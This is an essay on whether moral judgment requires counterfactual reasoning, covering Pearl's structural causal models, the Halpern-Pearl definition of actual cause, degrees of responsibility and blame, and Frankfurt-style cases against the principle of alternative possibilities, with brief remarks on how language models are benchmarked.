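# Does moral judgment require counterfactual reasoning, and can language models do it reliably?

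## What counterfactual reasoning is, and three ways moral judgment might need it

Counterfactual reasoning is reasoning about what would have happened if something had been different. People do it when they regret a decision or look for the cause of an accident, and many moral judgments seem to rest on it too.

Suppose a nurse omits a dose of medicine and the patient dies. How much people blame the nurse for the death seems to depend on whether the dose would have saved the patient. Even if the patient would have died anyway, the nurse was careless and may deserve a reprimand. The more serious charge, that the omission caused the death, is true if the dose would have worked and false if not. Nobody can observe whether it would have worked, because the patient never got it.

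A *counterfactual* is a statement about what would have happened had something been different, such as "if the nurse had given the dose, the patient would have lived". Anyone who knows that the patient died should accept "if the nurse did give the dose, it failed", but it does not follow that if the nurse *had* given the dose, it *would have* failed. The "did" sentence takes the death as given, while the "had" sentence leaves open whether the patient would have died. The computer scientist Judea Pearl (2013), in *Structural counterfactuals*, draws the same contrast with the Kennedy assassination: most people accept that if Oswald didn't kill Kennedy then someone else did, but few accept that if Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have.

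### Nearest worlds

Neither half of a counterfactual describes anything that happened, so it is not obvious what could make one true. The most popular answer in philosophy, which Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis worked out in the late 1960s and early 1970s, uses possible worlds, meaning complete ways that things might have gone. In the simplified form in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019), "if A were the case, C would be the case" is true if and only if C holds in all of the closest worlds in which A holds. For the nurse, we take the worlds that differ from the actual one only as much as giving the dose requires, and check whether the patient lives in all of them. We ignore worlds with a contaminated vial or a power cut an hour later.

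This explains why adding a detail to the if-clause can reverse a counterfactual's conclusion. It can be true that the patient would have lived if the nurse had given the dose, and also that the patient would have died if the nurse had given the dose from a contaminated vial. Both can hold because the worlds where the vial is contaminated are more distant from the actual world than the nearest worlds where the nurse gives the dose.

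This account depends on what "closest" means. Lewis first took it to mean overall similarity, and accepted that this was vague because counterfactuals are vague too. Kit Fine objected in 1975 with a story about President Nixon and a button that launches nuclear missiles. If Nixon had pressed it, there would have been a nuclear war. But a world in which he presses it and a short circuit stops the missiles is far more like the actual world than one in which the war happens, so overall similarity gives the wrong answer. Someone defending the nurse could argue in the same way that the patient would have died anyway, since a world where the patient gets the dose and dies of some fluke closely resembles the actual one, but nobody would accept that as an excuse.

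Lewis replied in 1979 by ranking the criteria for similarity. The first is avoiding large breaches of natural law and the second is matching the actual past exactly, while a rough resemblance in later events counts for little or nothing. This ranking handles the Nixon case, but not one from Sidney Morgenbesser in which someone declines to bet on heads and the coin comes up heads. Surely they would have won had they bet. That judgment holds the coin's landing fixed even though it came after the decision not to bet, and Lewis admitted he did not know what to make of it.

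### Three steps on a causal model

Pearl's alternative uses mechanisms instead of similarity. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) defines a *structural causal model* by four parts: background variables, variables inside the model, a function for each inside variable that gives its value in terms of the others and the background, and a probability distribution over the background variables.

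The nurse example needs only a small model. Let D be 1 if the nurse gives the dose and 0 if not, and let S be 1 if the patient survives and 0 if not. The background condition is the patient's type. Of these patients, 50% survive with or without the dose, 30% survive only with it, and 20% die either way. The equation for S therefore gives 1 for the first group, the value of D for the second, and 0 for the third. A second equation determines D from whatever normally leads the nurse to give the dose or forget it.

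An *intervention* sets a variable to a chosen value from outside, whatever would normally have fixed it. In the model, that means deleting the equation for D and writing D = 1 in its place. Pearl evaluates a counterfactual in three steps, called abduction, action and prediction:

1. Infer the background conditions from what happened. This patient went untreated and died, so the patient did not belong to the sturdy half. That leaves the treatable 30 and the hopeless 20 out of every 100.
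2. Change the act. Set D to 1 and leave the rest of the model alone.
3. Recompute the outcome. The patient now survives if treatable and dies if beyond help.

Writing $S_{D=1}$ for the patient's survival had the nurse given the dose, the result is

$$P(S_{D=1}=1 \mid D=0,\ S=0) = \frac{0.30}{0.30+0.20} = 0.60$$

With treatment, 80% of patients survive (the sturdy 50 plus the treatable 30). That figure is right for a patient we know nothing else about. But this patient's death is evidence about what kind of patient this was, and it lowers the chance that treatment would have saved them. Blaming the nurse because of the 80% figure skips the first step, which is to take that evidence into account.

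The steps also give the right answers for Nixon and the coin. Setting the button to "pressed" leaves the wiring unchanged, so the missiles launch, and how the coin lands is a background condition that the bet does not affect. *What is a counterfactual?*, an introduction on the web forum LessWrong, illustrates the extra demand with a die. To rerun a game with one move changed, one must know whether the rerun uses the same roll or a fresh one. Pearl's method requires someone to supply the equations, and philosophers dispute whether anyone can explain what the equations mean without relying on counterfactuals.

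The 60% rests on two assumptions. One is that the omission had nothing to do with the patient's condition. If nurses instead skip the dose twice as often for patients beyond help, those patients count double in the calculation, and the figure falls to 30/(30+40), or about 43%.

The other assumption is that the dose never kills anyone. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, study the probability of necessity, which is the chance that an outcome would not have occurred without a given cause, when both in fact occurred. With the omission as the cause and death as the outcome, their formula subtracts the death rate with the dose from the death rate without it, then divides by the death rate without it. This gives (0.5 − 0.2)/0.5, again 60%. If the dose might kill some patients, the same data show only that the probability is between 60% and 100%.

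The top of the range comes from a second hypothetical ward, where 30% of patients survive either way, 50% survive only if treated, and the dose kills the remaining 20%, who would have lived without it. A trial on this ward would give the same results as on the first, with 80% of treated patients and 50% of untreated patients surviving. But here the dose would have saved every patient who dies untreated. The probability that it would have saved the patient is therefore 100% on this ward and 60% on the first, even though the omission, the death and the trial data are the same.

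### Three levels of causal question

Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels, which *The Three Layer Causal Hierarchy* pairs with seeing, doing and imagining. Association concerns which things occur together in the data. Intervention concerns what happens if someone acts. The counterfactual level concerns what would have happened if something had been different, in a case whose outcome is already known.

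On the nurse's ward, association and intervention give the same numbers if the omissions are haphazard. Bareinboim and colleagues constructed an example in which all three levels give different results. Some people have a natural resistance to a disease. Only resistant people develop high blood pressure, and physicians tend to prescribe a certain drug for high blood pressure. The drug helps resistant patients and harms everyone else. Treated patients therefore do well in the records, mainly because so many of them are resistant.

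| Level | Question | Nurse's dose | Blood-pressure example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | What share survive in the records, with and without treatment? | 80% and 50% | 74% and 32% |
| Intervention | What share would survive if everyone got the treatment, or if no one did? | 80% and 50% | 25% and 40% |
| Counterfactual | Of those who went without and died, what share would have survived with it? | 60% | 2% |

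This drug would have saved about one in fifty of the patients who died after it was withheld, but someone who read only the records would condemn a doctor for withholding it from one of them.

Bareinboim and colleagues also proved that, for almost all structural causal models, complete data at one level are not enough to answer every question at the higher levels. The two wards with identical trials are a small example of this.

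*The Probability of Causation* (Dawid, Musio and Murtas, 2017) also shows how little a trial can settle about a single person. In its example, Ann has a headache, and a large trial found that 30% of people recovered with aspirin and 12% without. Ann can use the trial directly to decide whether to take aspirin. But if she takes it and her headache goes away, the trial shows only that the probability that the aspirin cured it is between 60% and 100%. A larger trial would not narrow this range, because nobody can observe the same person both taking and not taking the pill.

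Courts often face the backward-looking question. A common rule of thumb treats causation as more likely than not when exposure more than doubles the risk. The nurse's omission meets this test because it multiplies the risk of death by 2.5 (50% against 20%). Dawid and colleagues point out that when the risk ratio is below 2, the probability of causation could still be above or below one half.

Sometimes a second kind of data settles what would have happened. Tian and Pearl invented a lawsuit over a Mr. A, who chose to take a drug and died. In a trial, 16 in every 1,000 patients died on the drug and 14 in every 1,000 died without it. The case looks weak, since the usual formula gives only a 12.5% probability that the drug caused his death. But when patients chose for themselves, half took the drug, and the deaths were 2 per 1,000 among takers and 28 per 1,000 among those who declined. Because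 those who declined were half the population, their deaths amount to 14 per 1,000 overall, which is the trial's entire death rate without the drug. So none of the people who chose the drug would have died without it, and Mr. A would have lived. The numbers are contrived, but the example shows that the right answer can be very far from the obvious one.

Not everyone accepts the distinction between the upper two levels. *Multiteam semantics for interventionist counterfactuals* (2023) reports an objection from the philosopher Tim Maudlin, that the definition of an intervention already involves counterfactuals. The objection has some merit, and Pearl himself calls forward-looking questions about actions "prospective" counterfactuals. But there is still a practical difference for blame, because a trial can establish the 80% but no trial could distinguish between the two wards.

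A counterfactual also has no definite answer until we specify what would have replaced the act. Ann might have taken three aspirins, or gone to bed with a wet towel around her head. The nurse might have given the dose on time, given it two hours late, or called a doctor. When several people could each have saved the patient, these three steps aren't enough to determine which of them actually caused the death. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) approaches this problem through an example with a patient and two doctors on successive days.

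### Predictions and invented dilemmas

Two other kinds of thinking are easy to confuse with counterfactual reasoning. One is prediction. Before a nurse gives the dose, the correct probability that it will work is 80%, because there is no outcome yet to learn from.

People seem to respect the difference. The psychologist Tobias Gerstenberg (2022), in *What would have happened?*, showed participants clips of colliding billiard balls. Some judged whether ball B would go through a gate if ball A weren't there, and others judged whether it would have gone through if A hadn't been there. A block in front of the gate sometimes moved, so the two answers could differ. Participants' judgments of whether A *caused* B to go through closely fitted the "would have" judgments and were not predicted by the "would" judgments.

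Judging an invented dilemma usually doesn't require counterfactual reasoning in the sense used here, even though the case is fictional. Suppose a nurse has one dose of a drug and two dying patients. The description usually states what will follow from each choice, so the reader only has to weigh the outcomes. The reader doesn't have to infer hidden conditions from a known result and then work out what would have happened if something had been different. A person or a machine could therefore do well on many such dilemmas without working out a counterfactual.

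### Content, process and sensitivity

The claim that moral judgment depends on counterfactuals can mean at least three things.

The *content requirement* is the claim that a moral verdict is true only if some counterfactual is true. It may hold for only some verdicts. "The omission caused the patient's death" seems to need a counterfactual, while "the nurse was careless" does not. Where the requirement holds, it limits which verdicts can be true, but not how people reach them. Suppose a pathologist tells the ward manager that the missed dose would have saved the patient, and the manager believes this and blames the nurse. If the pathologist is right, the manager's verdict meets the content requirement, even though the manager didn't work out the counterfactual.

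The content requirement may be too demanding if read strictly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Alan Hájek's argument that most ordinary counterfactuals are false, because physics leaves a tiny chance of almost any outcome. On that view, "the patient would have lived" would hardly ever be true. Some philosophers reply that ordinary conversation rightly ignores such remote chances. A defender of the content requirement could also settle for "would very probably have lived", which is the most a hospital inquiry could establish.

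The *process requirement* is the claim that a judge must internally work out a counterfactual to reach the verdict, whether by Pearl's three steps or some rougher substitute. *Counterfactual Reasoning as the Missing Link Between Statistical AI and Human Cognition* describes this work as holding the actual world and an alternative in mind together while suppressing the pull of what actually happened. Doing this work does not guarantee a true verdict. A member of the hospital's review board might go through all three steps carefully but rely on an outdated textbook on which no patient is beyond help, and so conclude that the dose would have saved a patient who was past saving. This member would meet the process requirement but fail the content requirement.

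The *sensitivity requirement* is the claim that a competent judge's verdict would change if the morally relevant facts changed, but not if only irrelevant details did, such as the nurse's accent. The first half resembles a condition that Robert Nozick placed on knowledge in 1981, that a person who knows something would not have believed it if it had been false. A second manager, who blames the nurse on duty whenever a patient dies, will sometimes be right, and will then meet the content requirement. But this manager fails the sensitivity requirement, because they would have blamed the nurse even if the patient had been beyond help. The manager who relied on the pathologist would have dropped the charge in that case, still without doing any counterfactual reasoning, because a good pathologist would have reported that the patient was beyond help.

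So a judge who is poor at working out counterfactuals could still give good verdicts if the process requirement is false and something else, such as reliable testimony or a well-made rule, keeps the verdicts matched to the facts. One can test sensitivity by changing one fact in the description of a case and checking whether the verdict changes. Process is much harder to establish, because two judges can reach the same verdicts in different ways.

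### Language models and how researchers score them

A *language model* is a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. It writes answers by making these predictions one after another. Developers usually train it further to follow instructions. A *reasoning model* is a language model trained to write out intermediate steps before it answers. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of questions with agreed answers, used to compare models. *Chance level* is the score expected from guessing, which is 50% on balanced yes/no questions and 25% on questions with four equally likely options. A score of 55% on balanced yes/no questions is therefore only slightly better than guessing.

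A model can score well above chance without reasoning counterfactually if the questions don't require it. A benchmark might give the figures for the nurse's ward and ask whether the dose would, more likely than not, have saved the patient who died. The correct answer is yes, at 60%, but a model that merely repeats the 80% success rate also answers yes. If instead 70% of patients survive untreated, 10% survive only if treated and 20% die either way, treated patients still survive 80% of the time, but the chance that the dose would have saved the patient who died is 10/(10+20), or 33%. A model that skips the first of Pearl's steps still answers yes, which is now wrong.

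## Causing an outcome when others would have caused it anyway

Blaming someone for an outcome usually presupposes that they caused it. A drunk driver who gets home safely deserves blame for driving drunk, but not for a death. If someone causes an outcome only when it would not have happened without what they did, then blame for outcomes always depends on a counterfactual, and the content requirement holds for such blame.

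The law's basic test of causation is the *but-for test*, on which an act caused an outcome only if the outcome would not have happened without the act. The U.S. Supreme Court relied partly on this test in *Delligatti v. United States* (2025). A man who had recruited gang members to carry out a killing argued that New York's murder law also covers killing by omission, and that an omission involves no use of force. The Court rejected his argument by seven votes to two. The majority reasoned that, under the but-for test, parents who refuse to feed a child cause the child's death just as much as parents who poison one.

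In *Causation*, Lewis (1973) built a philosophical theory on the same idea. When two events both occurred, the second depends causally on the first if it would not have occurred without the first. Lewis held that dependence is enough for causation but not necessary, because in some cases something else would have brought about the outcome anyway.

### Two cases that break the test

In *preemption*, one cause brings about an outcome that a backup would otherwise have produced. In the standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters it, but if she hadn't thrown, Billy's rock would have shattered it instead. The but-for test therefore implies that Suzy didn't cause the bottle to shatter, although she plainly did. If the bottle belonged to a neighbor, Billy's throw would hardly excuse her from paying for it.

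An outcome is *overdetermined* when two or more causes bring it about together and each would have been enough alone. In an example from Halpern's *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015), company A dumps 100 kilograms of pollutant into a river, company B dumps 60, and the fish die. If 50 kilograms are enough to kill the fish, each company can truthfully say that the fish would have died without its waste, so neither counts as a cause under a strict but-for test. Courts have generally rejected this kind of defense. When two negligently started fires merge and burn down a house that either fire would have destroyed alone, courts hold both parties liable.

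Lewis handled preemption by counting an event as a cause if a chain of dependence connects it to the effect. Suppose a poisoner puts a slow poison in someone's tea, and a second poisoner, who was ready to do the same, sees this and goes home. The death does not depend on the first poisoner's act, because the second would have poisoned the tea otherwise. But the death does depend on the poison in the victim's blood an hour later, since by then the second poisoner has left, and that poison depends on the first poisoner's act. This chain makes the first poisoner's act a cause of the death.

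A chain of dependence doesn't connect Suzy's throw to the bottle's breaking. As the philosopher Ned Hall points out in *Two Concepts of Causation*, Billy's rock is already in the air, so the bottle would still have broken if Suzy's rock had vanished at any point in its flight. Chains can also count too many things as causes. In another of Hall's stories, Billy runs to stop Suzy from breaking a window, but trips and fails to reach her. The window's breaking depends on the trip and the trip depends on the running, so Billy's attempt to save the window counts as a cause of its breaking, even though nobody would blame him for it.

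Suzy's throw can cause the bottle to shatter even if it makes no difference to when or how the bottle shatters. Hall gives an example he credits to Steve Yablo, in which Billy throws a "smart rock" with an onboard computer programmed to make sure that the bottle shatters exactly when and how it actually does. Suzy's rock breaks the bottle in just that way, so the smart rock never has to intervene. If she hadn't thrown, the smart rock would have shattered the bottle at the same time and in the same way.

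Lewis set overdetermination aside in a footnote because he had no firm opinions about it. But a judge has to rule even when either of two polluters would have caused the harm alone.

### The Halpern-Pearl definition

In 2001, the computer scientist Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a definition of an *actual cause*, meaning a cause of a particular event. They revised it in 2005, and Halpern simplified it in 2015. The basic idea is that an act that made no difference as things stood may make a difference once we hold certain other facts fixed.

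Take a structural causal model $M$ with background conditions $u$. Write $(M,u)\models\psi$ for "ψ is true in this model under these conditions", and $[Y\leftarrow y]$ for an intervention that sets $Y$ to $y$. On the 2015 version, $X=x$ is an actual cause of an outcome $\varphi$ if it meets three conditions:

1. Both happened: $(M,u)\models X=x$ and $(M,u)\models\varphi$.
2. For some set $W$ of other variables, with actual values $w$, and some alternative value $x'$,
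$$(M,u)\models[X\leftarrow x',\ W\leftarrow w]\,\neg\varphi$$
In words, if $X$ had been different while the variables in $W$ stayed as they actually were, the outcome would not have happened.
3. Nothing in $X=x$ is superfluous: no smaller part of it meets the first two conditions. Otherwise "Suzy threw and sneezed" would be a cause.

If $W$ is empty, the second condition is just the but-for test, so every but-for cause is still a cause.

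For the bottle, let $ST$ and $BT$ be 1 if Suzy and Billy throw, $SH$ and $BH$ be 1 if their rocks hit the intact bottle, and $BS$ be 1 if it shatters. The equations are

$$SH=ST,\qquad BH=BT\wedge\neg SH,\qquad BS=SH\vee BH$$

so Billy's rock hits only if he throws and Suzy's rock doesn't hit. In fact both threw, Suzy's rock hit, Billy's didn't, and the bottle shattered. To test Suzy's throw:

1. Hold $BH$ at its actual value of 0.
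2. Set $ST$ to 0. Then $SH$ is also 0.
3. Recompute. Neither rock hits, so $BS=0$ and the bottle survives.

Suzy's throw is therefore a cause. Billy's throw is not, because if $BT$ is set to 0, Suzy's rock still hits and the bottle still shatters, whichever other variables are held at their actual values.

The fish in the river die if $A+B\geq 50$. If $A$ is set to 0 and $B$ is held at its actual value of 60, the fish still die. They also die if $B$ is set to 0 and $A$ is held at 100. If both are set to 0, the fish live. So the two acts of dumping together are a cause, and each is what Halpern calls *part* of a cause.

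The earlier versions reach a different result because they allow us to set the variables in $W$ to values they did not actually have. Suppose company B had dumped nothing. Then the fish would have died if A dumped its 100 kilograms and lived if it didn't, so A's dumping is a cause in its own right, and by the same reasoning so is B's. Without a further condition, we could also imagine Suzy not throwing and conclude that Billy broke the bottle. The earlier versions therefore require that the outcome still occur when we restore the candidate cause, even if we also return any of the variables outside $W$ to their actual values. Billy's throw fails this condition because if he throws, Suzy doesn't, and $BH$ returns to its actual value of 0, the bottle stays whole.

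Changing how much pollutant it takes to kill the fish shows where the tests come apart:

| Kilograms needed to kill the fish | But-for test | 2015 definition | Earlier definitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | A and B are each causes | A and B are each causes | A and B are each causes |
| 80 | Only A | Only A | A, and also B if A could have dumped an intermediate amount |
| 50 | Neither | A and B together, neither alone | A and B are each causes |

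The result in the middle row is awkward. Halpern observes that the law would typically treat B as a contributing cause here, and it is odd for B's status as a cause to depend on whether A could have dumped, say, 40 kilograms instead of 100.

### Counterfactuals about altered circumstances

The Halpern-Pearl definition correctly counts Suzy's throw as a cause of the bottle shattering, and it still uses counterfactuals. It replaces "if Suzy hadn't thrown, the bottle would not have shattered", which is false, with "if Suzy hadn't thrown *and Billy's rock still hadn't hit*, the bottle would not have shattered", which is true. But the second statement describes a peculiar situation, in which Billy's accurate throw misses with nothing in its way. Most people who judge that Suzy broke the bottle would not think of this counterfactual, even if their judgment depends on it.

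The result also depends on the choice of variables. A model containing only the two throws and the shattering does not distinguish Suzy from Billy. To distinguish them, the person building the model has to add variables for whose rock hit, and so must already know whose did. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* acknowledges that there may be no single right model, and Halpern admits he knows of no convincing way to argue that a definition of causation is the right one.

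Equations alone don't seem to be enough for some cases. Suppose an assassin decides not to poison a victim's coffee, and a bodyguard puts in an antidote anyway. The earlier definitions count the antidote as a cause of the victim's survival, because it would have mattered if there had been poison. The 2015 version counts it as only part of a cause. Now suppose the assassin does add poison, but only because the bodyguard has put in the antidote. If we hold the poison fixed and remove the antidote, the victim dies, so every version counts the antidote as a cause of the victim's survival, even though the poison was added only because of the antidote.

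Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, had already argued for ranking situations by how normal they are. This ranking rules out the strange situation in which the assassin adds poison without the antidote. It may be a reasonable repair, especially since people's causal judgments seem to shift when someone breaks a norm. But if "normal" includes what people ought to do, causation is no longer a purely factual first step toward a moral verdict.

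The same 2008 paper also considers the NESS test, an alternative popular with legal theorists, which defines a cause as a *necessary element of a sufficient set* of conditions. Company A's waste passes because the set containing A's waste and the river, but not B's waste, is sufficient for the outcome and would not be sufficient without A's waste. Halpern proved that a version of the test is equivalent to the Halpern-Pearl definition under conditions that hold in all the examples he and Pearl had considered, so both identify the same causes in those examples, even though the NESS test appears to avoid counterfactuals.

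### Degrees of responsibility and blame

If we can count how many circumstances we must change before an act makes a difference, we can also measure how close it came to making one. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, define the *degree of responsibility* of an act for an outcome as

$$\frac{1}{k+1}$$

where $k$ is the smallest number of other variables that must change before the outcome depends on the act. An act that isn't a cause gets 0. They use the original version of the definition, which allows such changes.

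Suppose a candidate wins an election 11–0. One voter's choice makes no difference until five of the others switch, leaving the vote at 6–5, so $k=5$ and each voter has responsibility 1/6. If the vote is 6–5 to begin with, any one of the majority could have changed the result, so $k=0$ and each of them has responsibility 1. The six majority voters then have six units of responsibility between them, so these numbers aren't shares of a fixed total. Chockler (2016), in *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond*, reports that the measure matches how people allocate responsibility, at least qualitatively.

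As a guide to moral responsibility, this measure has some strange consequences. If ten people each give a victim a lethal dose of poison, nine would have to refrain before the tenth made a difference, so each gets a responsibility of 1/10. A murderer could apparently reduce their responsibility by recruiting accomplices. But if ten bystanders watch someone drown, and any one of them could have made the rescue alone, each gets the full 1, because a single change would have saved the victim. The second result seems right to me, since it gives no support to the excuse that nobody else helped either, but the first is much harder to accept.

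Responsibility in this sense takes the facts as known. The *degree of blame* allows for what the agent knew, by averaging responsibility over the situations $s$ that the agent considered possible before acting:

$$\text{degree of blame}=\sum_s \Pr(s)\times(\text{degree of responsibility in } s)$$

Chockler and Halpern illustrate the difference between responsibility and blame with a firing squad of ten marksmen, only one of whom has a live bullet. None of them knows who has it. They all fire and the prisoner dies. The one with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the death, and the others have 0. But if each thought it equally likely that any of them had the bullet, each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

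The nurse who omitted a dose is another example. The omission causes a death only among the 30% of patients who need the dose to survive, so a nurse who knew the ward's figures has a degree of blame of 0.30 beforehand. If we recalculate after the patient dies, it rises to the 0.60 we saw earlier. Chockler and Halpern note that different legal theories have used what the agent believed beforehand, what the agent *should* have believed, and what the agent believes afterwards. If we use what the agent believed beforehand, a nurse who sincerely thought the drug was useless would have a degree of blame of 0, even if the nurse could easily have looked it up.

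This kind of blame doesn't require having caused anything. The nine marksmen with blanks are one example, and company B is another when it takes 80 kilograms to kill the fish. If B thought A was equally likely to dump 40 or 100 kilograms, B's degree of blame is 1/2 on the 2015 definition, even though its waste turned out to make no difference.

Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave intentions and the agent's alternatives out of their definition of responsibility. Under that definition, President Truman was partly responsible for the deaths at Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but they say that judging whether the bombing was wrong also requires looking at what else he could have done.

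### Causing as producing

A simpler explanation is that Suzy broke the bottle because the rock she threw hit it. What Billy's rock would have done seems irrelevant. Some philosophers therefore define causation by physical processes. In Wesley Salmon and Phil Dowe's account, for example, causal processes carry conserved quantities such as energy or momentum, and exchange them when they interact.

Hall thinks "cause" covers two relations. *Dependence* is the but-for relation. In *production*, one event helps bring about another through a chain of intermediate events without gaps in space or time. The laws of nature and the process itself determine whether production holds. Adding Billy doesn't change the process that leads from Suzy's arm to the broken glass, so it can't change whether she broke the bottle. Hall tentatively analyzes production in terms of which events are just enough, given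 the laws, to guarantee the effect, not what would have happened without them.

An outcome can also depend on an action that didn't produce it. In Hall's example, Suzy is now a bomber pilot and Billy is escorting her in a fighter. An enemy pilot would have shot Suzy down, but Billy shoots the enemy down first, hundreds of miles away, and Suzy completes her mission unaware of this. The bombing depends on Billy pulling the trigger, yet no process runs from his plane to hers. It seems natural to hold Billy partly responsible for the bombing, but the reason can't be that he produced it.

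Omissions are even harder for a production theory to explain. When a patient dies because a nurse didn't give a dose, nothing travels from the nurse to the patient. The disease produces the death, and the nurse is connected to the death only because the dose would have prevented it. Hall concludes that omissions can be causes only in the sense of dependence.

If dependence were enough for causation, though, far too many omissions would count as causes. Hall's typing depends on the President's failure to walk in and interrupt him. The patient would have lived if the hospital's gardener had come in and given the dose, but nobody blames the gardener. The law uses duties to limit which omissions count. In New York, an omission is a failure to perform a duty that the law imposes. Ordinary blame seems to work in roughly the same way, but this means that we use a moral or legal standard to pick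 out the relevant counterfactual.

A stricter production theorist can deny that omissions cause anything. *Production, not Dependence*, a dissertation on the metaphysics of causation, argues that causation is production only and that dependence belongs to the theory of explanation. On this view the nurse didn't cause the death, but we could still blame the nurse for failing to prevent it. That blame would still depend on what the dose would have done, because a person can fail to prevent a death only if it was preventable.

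### What this means for the content requirement

Suzy is to blame for the bottle even though it would have shattered without her. So blame for an outcome doesn't require simple dependence, and a content requirement that demands the but-for counterfactual in every case is false. (Preemption makes similar trouble for the idea that harming people means leaving them worse off than they would have been.)

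Someone who holds that moral judgment requires counterfactual reasoning can fall back on the more complex counterfactuals in the Halpern-Pearl definition. For harmful acts, I think the production theorist has the more natural account, since anyone who watched Suzy's rock hit the bottle has seen what makes it true that her throw broke it. But production can't account for omissions in this way, and a few cases seem to be counterexamples to both production and simple counterfactual dependence.

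Suppose Suzy's bomber has a second escort, who would have shot the enemy down if Billy hadn't. The bombing no longer depends on Billy, and he still didn't produce it, but Hall is somewhat inclined to give him part of the responsibility. The Halpern-Pearl definition can count Billy as a cause by holding fixed that the second escort never fired. If Suzy's plane instead has a shield that makes it invulnerable, the inclination to credit Billy largely disappears. Yet the definition can still count him as a cause if the model has a variable for whether the shield deflects a missile, by holding fixed that it never did. Hall leaves this problem unsolved. Kistler (2025), in *Metaphysics of Causation*, surveys the main theories, including counterfactual, interventionist and process accounts, and concludes that none provides a complete reductive analysis.

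The disagreement affects blame when two omissions overlap. Suppose the nurse forgets to give the dose, but the vial was empty anyway because the pharmacist forgot to fill it. Neither omission produced the death, and correcting only one would not have prevented it. On the original Halpern-Pearl definition, each is a cause with responsibility 1/2, because the nurse's omission would have mattered if the pharmacist had filled the vial, and vice versa. Someone who rejects using such altered circumstances to decide causation has to say that both were careless but neither is to blame for the death.

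## Blame and the ability to do otherwise

Blame doesn't always depend on an outcome. A nurse who withholds a dose out of spite has done wrong even if the patient recovers. Puzzles about what caused a death don't affect this kind of blame, but a different argument ties it to counterfactuals:

1. A person is blameworthy for an act only if that person could have done otherwise.
2. "Could have done otherwise" is a claim about what would have happened if something, such as the person's choice, had been different.
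3. So a verdict of blame is true only if some counterfactual is true, and anyone who reaches the verdict has to judge that counterfactual.

The argument establishes at most the content requirement for blame. The process requirement needs further support, because a ward manager can assume the nurse was free to give the dose and look into it only if the nurse says the medicine cabinet was jammed.

### Why blame seems to need an alternative

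Philosophers call the first premise the *principle of alternative possibilities*. It matters to them mainly because of determinism, the thesis that the past and the laws of nature leave only one possible future. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities* (2020), people on both sides of the debate over determinism and responsibility usually took the principle for granted until about fifty years ago.

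Ordinary excuses seem to support the view that blame requires the ability to do otherwise. If Kurt steals John's lunch, we blame him. But if a bully or a neurological disorder forced him to do it, blame seems out of place, apparently because he had no choice.

Another argument relies on the principle that "ought" implies "can", meaning that nobody has a duty to do the impossible. Suppose Kristin robs a bank. If she is blameworthy, she ought not to have robbed it. If she ought not to have robbed it, she could have refrained. So if she is blameworthy, she could have refrained. This argument doesn't work for praise, because someone who acts well has done what they ought to do, but this section concerns only blame.

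The principle needs one amendment. Tom becomes violent when drunk, and by the time he punches someone he can't stop himself. We still blame him, because he could have stayed sober. Defenders of the principle therefore allow the alternative to come earlier, when the person's choices were shaping the later act. For a nurse too exhausted to read a chart, the alternative might have been turning down a third shift in a row.

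### Frankfurt's hidden intervener

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt (1969) argued in *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* that the principle is false. In his example, Jones has decided for his own reasons to do something when someone threatens him with a terrible penalty unless he does it. In one version, the threat frightens Jones so badly that he forgets his decision and acts from fear alone, and Frankfurt says he isn't responsible. In another, Jones would have given in to the threat, but he acts on his original decision. Here he seems just as responsible as if nobody had threatened him. Jones couldn't have resisted the threat in either version, so his excuse in the first must be that he acted *because of* it.

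One could object that Jones was always free to defy the threat and take the penalty. Frankfurt therefore replaced the threat with a man called Black, who wants Jones to perform a certain act but prefers not to intervene unless he has to. Black can tell what Jones is about to decide, perhaps because Jones's face twitches only before one of the two choices. If Jones is about to decide against the act, Black will use hypnosis, a potion or direct control of Jones's brain to make him decide on it and carry it out. Jones decides on the act by himself, so Black does nothing. Jones could not have done otherwise, yet he seems exactly as responsible as he would have been if Black had not been there.

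This case has the same structure as preemption, with Black as the waiting backup. Frankfurt supports his verdict with the counterfactual that Jones would have acted the same way if he had been able to do otherwise. But that counterfactual can't be what makes Jones responsible, because the frightened Jones had also made up his mind beforehand and presumably would have done the same thing without the threat, yet he has an excuse. Their responsibility differs because they acted for different reasons.

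### Does Jones have an alternative after all?

Some defenders of the principle look for a small alternative that Black leaves open to Jones. In a version by the philosopher John Martin Fischer, Black has put a device in Jones's brain that will make him vote Republican if he shows any inclination to vote for the Democrat. Jones votes Republican without the device intervening. He could not have voted for the Democrat, but he could have shown an inclination to, and then he would have voted Republican because of the device rather than on his own.

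Fischer calls such alternatives "flickers of freedom" and doubts that they can explain responsibility. If Jones had wavered, Black's device would have taken over and controlled his vote. It is hard to see why that possibility should make Jones responsible for the vote he actually cast. Defenders reply that he would at least have refrained from making the choice himself, which may be enough of an alternative.

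A more influential reply is about the sign Black relies on. If the sign guarantees how Jones will vote, then something settled his choice before he made it, and anyone who thinks determinism rules out responsibility will deny that he is responsible. If the sign doesn't guarantee his vote, Jones could still have voted for the Democrat after showing it, so he had an alternative. Either way, the case is not an example of a responsible person with no alternative.

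Fischer answers by granting, for the sake of argument, that Jones isn't responsible if the sign guarantees his vote. Even then, Black can't be the reason Jones isn't responsible, because Black did nothing. So the mere fact that Black closed off the alternatives doesn't excuse Jones.

Derk Pereboom instead described a case in which nothing guarantees the choice. Joe is thinking about claiming an illegal tax deduction. He will change his mind only if a strong moral reason occurs to him, which could happen at any moment but might not persuade him. A neuroscientist has implanted a device that will make Joe cheat if such a reason does occur to him. None does, and Joe cheats. He seems responsible, although he could not have decided against cheating without first setting off the device. A critic could call the possibility of having that moral thought a flicker of freedom, but having it would not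 amount to deciding to pay his taxes.

Others imagine that Black blocks every neural pathway in Jones's brain except the one Jones actually uses. Critics respond that a brain with only one open pathway looks much like a brain whose choices are determined.

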